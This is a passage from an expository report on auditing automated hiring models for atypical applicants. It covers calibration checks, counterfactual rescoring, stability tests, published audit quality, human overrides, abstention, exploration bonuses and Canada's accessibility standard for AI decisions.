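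Correcting scores is riskier than flagging them. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) warns that corrections can fit noise when a group has very few cases at a given score. Corrections may also be unnecessary. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) reports that a 2024 study by Hansen and others found ordinary models for tabular data were often already fairly well multicalibrated. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) adds that in some of that study's tests, training a well-calibrated model on all the data worked better than setting some aside for multicalibration.

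Companies have rarely used multicalibration. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say this is partly because the groups are hard to list by hand, and they present a version that doesn't require a manual list. Their method may help a vendor with millions of applicants, but it cannot supply missing outcomes.

### Changing an application and resubmitting it

Auditors can also test real decisions the way the résumé experiments did, by changing an application and scoring it again. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes doing this for every decision. The auditor replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and inputs closely related to them, with those of the advantaged group and leaves everything else the same. If a rejected applicant would now pass, the audit marks the decision as harmful and a person reviews it.

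Barach tested the method on census records, treating high income as passing the screen. In 0.9% of its decisions, the model rejected someone who would have passed after rescoring. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of these cases, compared with 6% when reviewers chose people by group. This is limited evidence for the method, because Barach uses the same rescoring to define harm and to look for it. An auditor could find every case by reviewing only the rejections that the rescoring reverses.

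The audit also explains each change in score, but the explanation can be incomplete. One person's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, but the listed effects of sex, age and race account for only about 21.5 of the 38 points, because the explanation uses a simpler model than the one under audit. The method tests only the characteristics on its list, so it would miss the woman with the three-year gap unless the list included career gaps.

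Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, use invented applicants. Language models write 100 basic résumés for five jobs, then add signals of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Some of the applicants are unqualified, so the test can also catch a model that wrongly promotes people. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calculate nine measures for each of ten versions of the résumés and correct for the number of tests. In their example, most results fell within the limits they had set. One of the borderline results came from the neutral version, which contained none of these signals, so a warning from this kind of audit doesn't necessarily indicate bias.

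A stability test changes the input in a way that should not affect the score. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer job applicants' personalities from résumés and online profiles. They identified inputs that the vendors treated as interchangeable, such as a résumé and a LinkedIn profile, and submitted both versions for up to 94 graduate students. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals, and preferred 0.95.

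| Comparison | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same résumé in two file formats | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to above 0.99 |
| Same résumé about a month later | identical scores | 0.96 to above 0.99 |
| Résumé and LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | as low as 0.09 |

The ranges cover the different personality traits. Humantic AI scored the résumés and the profiles four months apart, which may explain part of its low figure, but Crystal scored both on the same day.

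Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid test for high-stakes decisions. They tested the products in 2020 and 2021 on students in technical fields, so the exact figures may not apply to current versions or other applicants. Still, disagreements this large are hard to excuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, Crystal gave two people about 30 for "steadiness" from a plain-text résumé and about 60 from a PDF. Two others scored about half as high from the PDF as from the plain text.

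A correlation can hide a few such cases, so an auditor should also compare the size of the changes between groups of applicants divided by unusualness. This comparison doesn't require job outcomes, so all 880 of the most unusual applicants could take part. But a model that consistently misjudges an unfamiliar qualification would still pass.

### Estimating the worst case

An audit that looks only at averages can miss how badly a model might treat one person. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, predicts rare large values from the largest ones observed. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the differences in a model's score when a person's race or sex is changed. In one example, a neural network estimated people's chances of a high income from census data. The researchers generated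 thousands of realistic cases, changed the race in each, and fitted a distribution to the 50 largest disadvantages in each group.

On average, recording a Black person as White raised the estimated chance by 3 percentage points, but the expected largest increase among 1,000 Black people was about 42 points. When the researchers retrained the network with a standard method for reducing bias, the average gap in error rates between the groups shrank, but the expected largest increase grew to 80 points. Across their experiments, methods designed to improve average fairness made the worst case significantly worse 35% of the time. An employer who has adjusted a model should therefore recheck individual score changes as well as the impact ratio.

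Prediction errors are harder to study in this way. If 8,800 employees' errors follow a normal distribution, the largest underprediction will be about 3.8 SDs even if the model is as accurate as possible, because someone had an exceptionally good year. Luck doesn't affect the score changes, provided the model always gives the same application the same score. The auditor could use the file-format test to estimate the largest change that an irrelevant detail might cause among the next 10,000 applicants, but the estimate will be wrong if the test cases include nobody like the worst-affected person.

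### What published audits report

Published bias audits do very little to check for misjudged outliers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's Local Law 144 by early November 2024. Nearly every audit covered only the sex and race groups that the law requires. For tools that give scores, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median, and the median may be far from the employer's cut-off.

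The data were often poor as well. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. A few audits used test data instead of real applicants, and some of these gave invented applicants random scores, which can't show how the tool treats people. The invented audit above had good data, but its clearest warning signs were in a division half as large as the smallest group for which the law requires an impact ratio.

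BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), which covers a tool from Harver, acknowledges the "absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms.

The psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend proposed a much broader framework in *American Psychologist* in 2023. *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Erdman, 2022) describes it as having 12 components in three categories. The first category covers how developers built the model and what it predicts. The second covers how employers use it and whom it affects. The third covers the cultural context, respect for the people affected and the quality of the research behind the vendor's claims. Landers and Behrend want the developer's own auditors to apply the framework first and independent auditors to apply it afterwards.

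An audit using the framework would catch problems that a table of errors can't show, such as a recruiter who never opens applications marked "not recommended". The framework is a guide to what an auditor should examine, but Erdman describes no specific test for people unlike the training data. Grouping applicants by how unusual they are would fit naturally into the framework's examination of the model's predictions.

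### Auditing one person

A statistician could object that none of this can show whether a model misjudged a particular person. If the firm hired the woman with the three-year gap and she did well, that would not prove her score of 0.30 was wrong, since three in ten people with that score should do well. She also can't repeat the year many times to show how often she would do well.

The objection is right about error rates, but a reviewer can still examine the basis for a score. In her case, the reviewer would find that the gap lowered her total by 1.5 and that the firm's records contain no evidence to support this penalty. For someone who stutters, the reviewer could check the transcript against the recording. For the former nurse, a programming exercise would provide evidence that the records lack.

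Reviewers can be biased too, especially if they see the score first, and they may find a plausible reason for almost any rejection. The employer can reduce this risk by mixing the selected applications with ordinary ones, hiding the scores and having two people assess each application separately.

A fault found in one case can also help the auditor find other affected applicants. Once a reviewer has questioned the gap penalty, the firm can remove it, rescore every applicant and count how many more would have passed. The firm could then start collecting outcomes for these applicants as a group.

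## What can be done for applicants a model judges poorly?

When an audit traces a poor score to a specific fault, such as the logistics firm's penalty for career gaps, the employer can remove it. Often there is no such fault, and the model just has little evidence about the applicant. The employer then needs better evidence about that applicant or a different way of training the model.

### The professor with the broken leg

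The simplest remedy is to have a person review the case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for this in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, and conclude that he won't go.

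Some facts about applicants are as decisive as a broken leg. If an applicant's screen reader skipped half of a reasoning test, her score is worthless as evidence of reasoning, and a recruiter can confirm what happened. Most unusual facts are less decisive. A recruiter may believe that years on a hospital ward have made the former nurse a careful programmer. That could be true, but nobody can check it from her résumé, so it is closer to a hunch than to the doctor's report.

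*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, someone considers the information informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Both methods can use the same information, including interviewers' ratings.

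The mechanical method usually predicts better than human judgement. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled studies of hiring and university admissions. They found that predictions were consistently less valid when people combined the information themselves, even when those people were experts who knew the jobs and organisations. For job performance, the mechanical method improved prediction by more than 50%, so if recruiters' overall judgements correlated 0.30 with performance, an equation using the same information would correlate above 0.45. Outside hiring, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found a smaller advantage of about 10% on average in studies of health and behaviour.

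Like other pooled validities, these figures provide little information about outliers. Suppose the equation has a validity of 0.45 for 97% of applicants and zero for the other 3%, while recruiters' judgements have a validity of 0.30 for everybody. The equation's overall validity is 0.44, well above the recruiters' 0.30, although the recruiters are better for the 3%.

### Managers who overruled a test

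*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happens when managers overrule a test. Fifteen firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job introduced an online questionnaire that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The ratings helped predict how long workers stayed. Among those who had left, workers rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red, in jobs that typically lasted about 99 days. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, NBER's summary of an early version of the study, reports that relying on the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%.

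In Hoffman and colleagues' study, managers saw applicants' ratings but could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the ratings of the applicants each manager had to choose from. Exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour, so the managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in return for better work. The data did not include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the higher-rated applicant may have turned the job down.

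The researchers defined exceptions by rating, regardless of the applicant's history, so the result doesn't show how well managers judge unusual people. The average could easily hide a few justified exceptions. If 95 of a manager's 100 exceptions left 10 days sooner than the people passed over would have, and the other five stayed 60 days longer, the exceptions would still leave 6.5 days sooner on average.

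Even so, the study is a good reason not to let recruiters overrule the model whenever they see fit. An employer could allow only overrides based on facts that somebody can check, such as a failed screen reader, and record each case to see how those hires turn out.

Reviewers also need time. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a finding that recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, reviewing 400 applications takes about three and a half hours. If software picked out the four most unusual ones, spending half an hour on each would add two hours.

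### When a model abstains

When a model abstains, it reports no score and the case passes to another procedure, such as human review. Models usually abstain when their confidence is low, for instance when a score falls between 0.40 and 0.60. That rule would not help the woman with the three-year gap, because her score of 0.30 looks fairly confident.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this kind of abstention on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, none about hiring. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more often, but the group that each model served worst gained less. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was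 to recognise hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

The cause is that the model is confident in some of its wrong answers. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then confidently report no fluid in patients who have fluid but no tube, and these are the patients who may still need a diagnosis.

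The same could happen in hiring. Suppose a model judges 900 of 1,000 ordinary applicants correctly, but only 8 of 20 applicants with long gaps in their work history. Abstaining near the cut-off removes 140 correct and 60 wrong judgements from the first group, and 5 correct and 4 wrong ones from the second. Among the people the model still judges, accuracy is 95% for ordinary applicants, up from 90%, and 27% for those with gaps, down from 40%. Abstention helps 60 of the 100 misjudged ordinary applicants, but only 4 of the 12 misjudged applicants with gaps.

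Jones and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of symmetrical distribution, more abstention raises a group's accuracy if the model is right about at least half of the group before it abstains on anyone, and lowers it otherwise.

An employer could instead make the model abstain on applicants who are far from the training data, whatever score it would have given them. That would catch the woman with the gap, but not someone whose inputs misleadingly look ordinary. Recruiters who start with the highest scores and stop when they have enough people may never reach an application without a score, so the employer must also decide what happens to those applications.

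### Training for the worst-served group

Abstention worked much better in these experiments for models trained with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). This method minimises the highest average error of any group, rather than the average error over everyone.

Suppose a model's average error is 0.10 for 98% of staff and 0.40 for the other 2%, and a change in its weights would make these errors 0.12 and 0.20. Ordinary training would not keep the change, because it raises the overall average from 0.106 to 0.122. Group DRO would keep it, because the largest group error falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

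Models that Jones and colleagues trained with group DRO had much more similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-served groups too. But the method needs a group label for every training case, and the smallest of the five datasets had nearly 12,000 examples. If a staff file included only two Deaf employees, group DRO would largely fit those two people's ratings, including any luck in them. The method also wouldn't help the former nurse, who doesn't belong to a group.

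### A different test, or the same test with an accommodation

A blind applicant could take the reasoning test in a format her screen reader can handle, and the former nurse could write a small program. The employer then has to decide whether the new score means the same thing as other applicants' scores.

One way to check an accommodation such as extra time is to compare how much it helps the applicants it is meant for with how much it helps everyone else. Suppose 25% more time raises dyslexic applicants' average from 20 marks to 26, and everyone else's from 26 to 27. Then the time limit was mainly holding back the dyslexic applicants. If the job doesn't require fast reading, relaxing the limit for them makes the scores more comparable. If everyone gained six marks instead, extra time would be an advantage to whoever received it.

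A stronger check is to test whether accommodated scores predict performance as well as ordinary ones do. This is Cleary's test with accommodated applicants as the group, so it might need about 200 of them with performance ratings, more than most employers have. The 2023 study by Kassir and others included people who used accommodations, but it examined adverse impact rather than whether their scores predicted performance. Most employers will therefore have to judge whether an accommodation changes the skill they want to measure.

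Giving these applicants a different test creates another problem, because tests differ in validity. Suppose a firm requires a predicted performance (validity times score) of +0.5 SD. Using Sackett and colleagues' revised average validities, an applicant would need to score +1.2 SD on a structured interview, +1.5 on a work sample or +2.6 on an unstructured interview. About 12%, 6% and 0.4% of applicants score that high. An applicant who was given an unstructured interview in place of a doubtful model would have almost no chance of passing. The firm could instead pass the same share of people on each test, but luck would then play a larger part in who passed the unstructured interview.

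### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

Another approach keeps the model but gives applicants credit for its uncertainty about them. The exploring model in *Hiring as Exploration* ranks people by

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × bonus, where bonus = √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄))

Here x lists the applicant's inputs, x̄ lists the averages of those inputs in the training data, and V measures how much the training cases vary around those averages. The bonus is nearly the square root of the leverage in linear regression, and it shrinks as the records include more people like the applicant.

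The bonus for the woman with the three-year gap is 0.43, calculated using only the gap and the hypothetical file of 2,000 staff. Multiplied by 1.96, it adds 0.85 to her predicted score of 0.30 and puts her ahead of nearly every ordinary applicant. Once the firm knew how ten people with such gaps had done, the addition would fall to 0.50, and after a hundred it would fall to 0.19. If those people did badly, the predictions for later applicants like her would fall as well, and the model would stop choosing them.

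The researchers tested the idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and one in ten interviews led to a hire. The exploring model and an ordinary one were first trained on records from 2016 and 2017. Each then selected as many people from 39,947 later applications as the recruiters had, and both were retrained after every 100 applicants.

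| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The models' hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants they selected. The researchers inferred the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records. This method is least reliable for applicants who were unlike anyone the company interviewed.

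More direct evidence comes from the applicants whom recruiters did interview. The company had hired 14% of those whom only the exploring model ranked in the top quarter of this group, and 10% of those whom only the ordinary model ranked there. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the applicants picked because of the bonus were worse.

The bonus responds to unusual histories as well as to ethnicity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the exploring model's Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so including ethnicity as an input had made Asian applicants look typical. Without it, their less common education and work histories stood out.

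These results come from past applications, so the exploring model could learn from an applicant it chose only if recruiters had interviewed that person. It probably learned more slowly than it would in live use.

A firm has less reason to explore when an applicant is rarer. Finding out how one person with a three-year gap performs is worthwhile if more such people will apply. Hardly anyone will share the former nurse's history, so the firm would learn little about later applicants by interviewing her. She would still get the bonus, because it depends on her distance from the data and not on how many similar people will apply, but it would help her more than the firm.

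### Canada's rule of consent

Accessibility Standards Canada's AI standard of December 2025 states that proportional data cannot eliminate statistical discrimination against outliers, so it gives the individual a choice. Under the standard, organisations must not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their understanding, their informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative.

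Under the standard, people affected by a decision can ask for it to be made without AI, or for a person to directly supervise the AI and verify the result. Disabled people must be able to get a decision made or supervised by someone with expertise in their needs. Organisations also need staff who can recognise when someone should not face an AI-assisted decision because they are an outlier. When serious harm threatens, organisations must not delay protective measures just because they cannot quantify the risk. This rule is important for groups too small to audit, because nobody can quantify their risk.

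The standard's definition of an "equivalent" alternative is weak because it covers availability, timeliness, cost and convenience but not accuracy. A note on consent does mention an "equally effective" process, but an employer could still meet the definition with a prompt, free and convenient interview that predicts almost nothing.

Applicants also can't easily give informed consent when the employer doesn't know which procedure is better for people like them. In Wang, Shen and Thaler's comparison, human employers penalised a reported disability far more than language models did, so someone who opts for a human might lower her chances. Offering every applicant the choice at least means nobody has to reveal a disability to get it.

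The standard is voluntary, so it binds only organisations that choose to comply, unless a law or regulation adopts its requirements. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce it but can recommend its standards to the responsible minister.

### The Trust Meter

OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (May 25, 2026) gives guidance on applying the standard. Jutta Treviranus chaired the standard's committee and also took part in the Trust Meter project, so the two documents are not independent.

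For a model trained to do one task, the specification recommends checking how similar each new case is to the training examples. Cases that differ substantially go to a human reviewer or get other special handling. The employer should validate the method on the cases it will receive, not only on standard test data.

The specification suggests that an employer using someone else's language model add filters to flag inputs the model is likely to handle badly. It also suggests asking the same question in several ways, since answers that change with the wording are a warning sign.

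OCAD University acknowledges that human reviewers may also be biased against atypical cases, and advises organisations to weigh that risk against the risks of automation. Reviewers become less attentive when errors are rare, so an employer can check their attention by occasionally including an invented case with a known right answer, without telling them it is invented.

The Trust Meter lets the employer choose the detection method and sets no threshold for how different a case must be, so a firm that flagged one applicant in ten thousand could say it followed the advice. It also presents no evidence that reviewers judge flagged applicants better than the model does. An employer could test this by randomly assigning flagged applicants to the model or a reviewer, then giving those who pass the same work-sample test.

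### Is statistical reasoning wrong for people who are not average?

*The tyranny of the average*, a University Affairs essay from the Inclusive Design Research Centre, argues that a statistical finding is accurate for the average person, less accurate for people further from the average and wrong for those at the edges of the data. This is much the same claim as in the Canadian definition, which describes statistical reasoning as inaccurate or wrong for people who are not average.

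Taken literally, the standard's statement would apply to nearly everyone. If "average" means within half a standard deviation of the mean, 38% of people are average on any one normally distributed trait, but fewer than 1% are average on five unrelated traits. Selection tests would then be wrong for the other 99%, yet they predict performance moderately well.

An average applicant's score can also be inaccurate. Suppose half of a firm's drivers have worked in towns, driving about 100 kilometres a day, and the other half have driven long distances, about 500 kilometres a day. An applicant used to driving 300 kilometres a day is exactly average but resembles nobody in the records. A score's accuracy depends on how much data the records contain about people like the applicant, and on whether the model's formula holds for them.

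The experiments with images and text support the weaker claim that predictions tend to be less accurate for atypical cases. One network in Su and colleagues' study still classified most images of unseen subtypes correctly.

An employer should discard a flagged applicant's score if it is simply wrong, but discarding it wastes information if it is only weaker evidence. Suppose the model's scores have a validity of 0.15 for flagged applicants, a reviewer's judgements have a validity of 0.19, and the two are uncorrelated. The best weighted combination has a validity of √(0.15² + 0.19²), or 0.24.

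To get that benefit, the reviewer can judge the application without seeing the score, and the employer can then combine the judgment and the score by formula. The employer will seldom know how valid either one is for unusual people, so the weights will be partly guesswork. They are easier to choose when a specific fact clearly invalidates the score. If the applicant's screen reader failed during the test, for example, the test score should get no weight.
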